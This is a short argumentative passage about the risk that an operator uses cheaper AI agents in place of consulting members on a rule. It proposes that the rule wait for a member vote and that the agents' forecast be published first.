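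The weakness of the supplement reply is that it does not guarantee that members will be consulted. Agents are cheaper and quicker than people, so an operator short of money may run the agents and never ask the members. The operator could prevent this by promising that the rule will not take effect until members have voted on it, and by publishing the agents' forecast before the vote. Members would then have the final say, and the vote would also test the agents.
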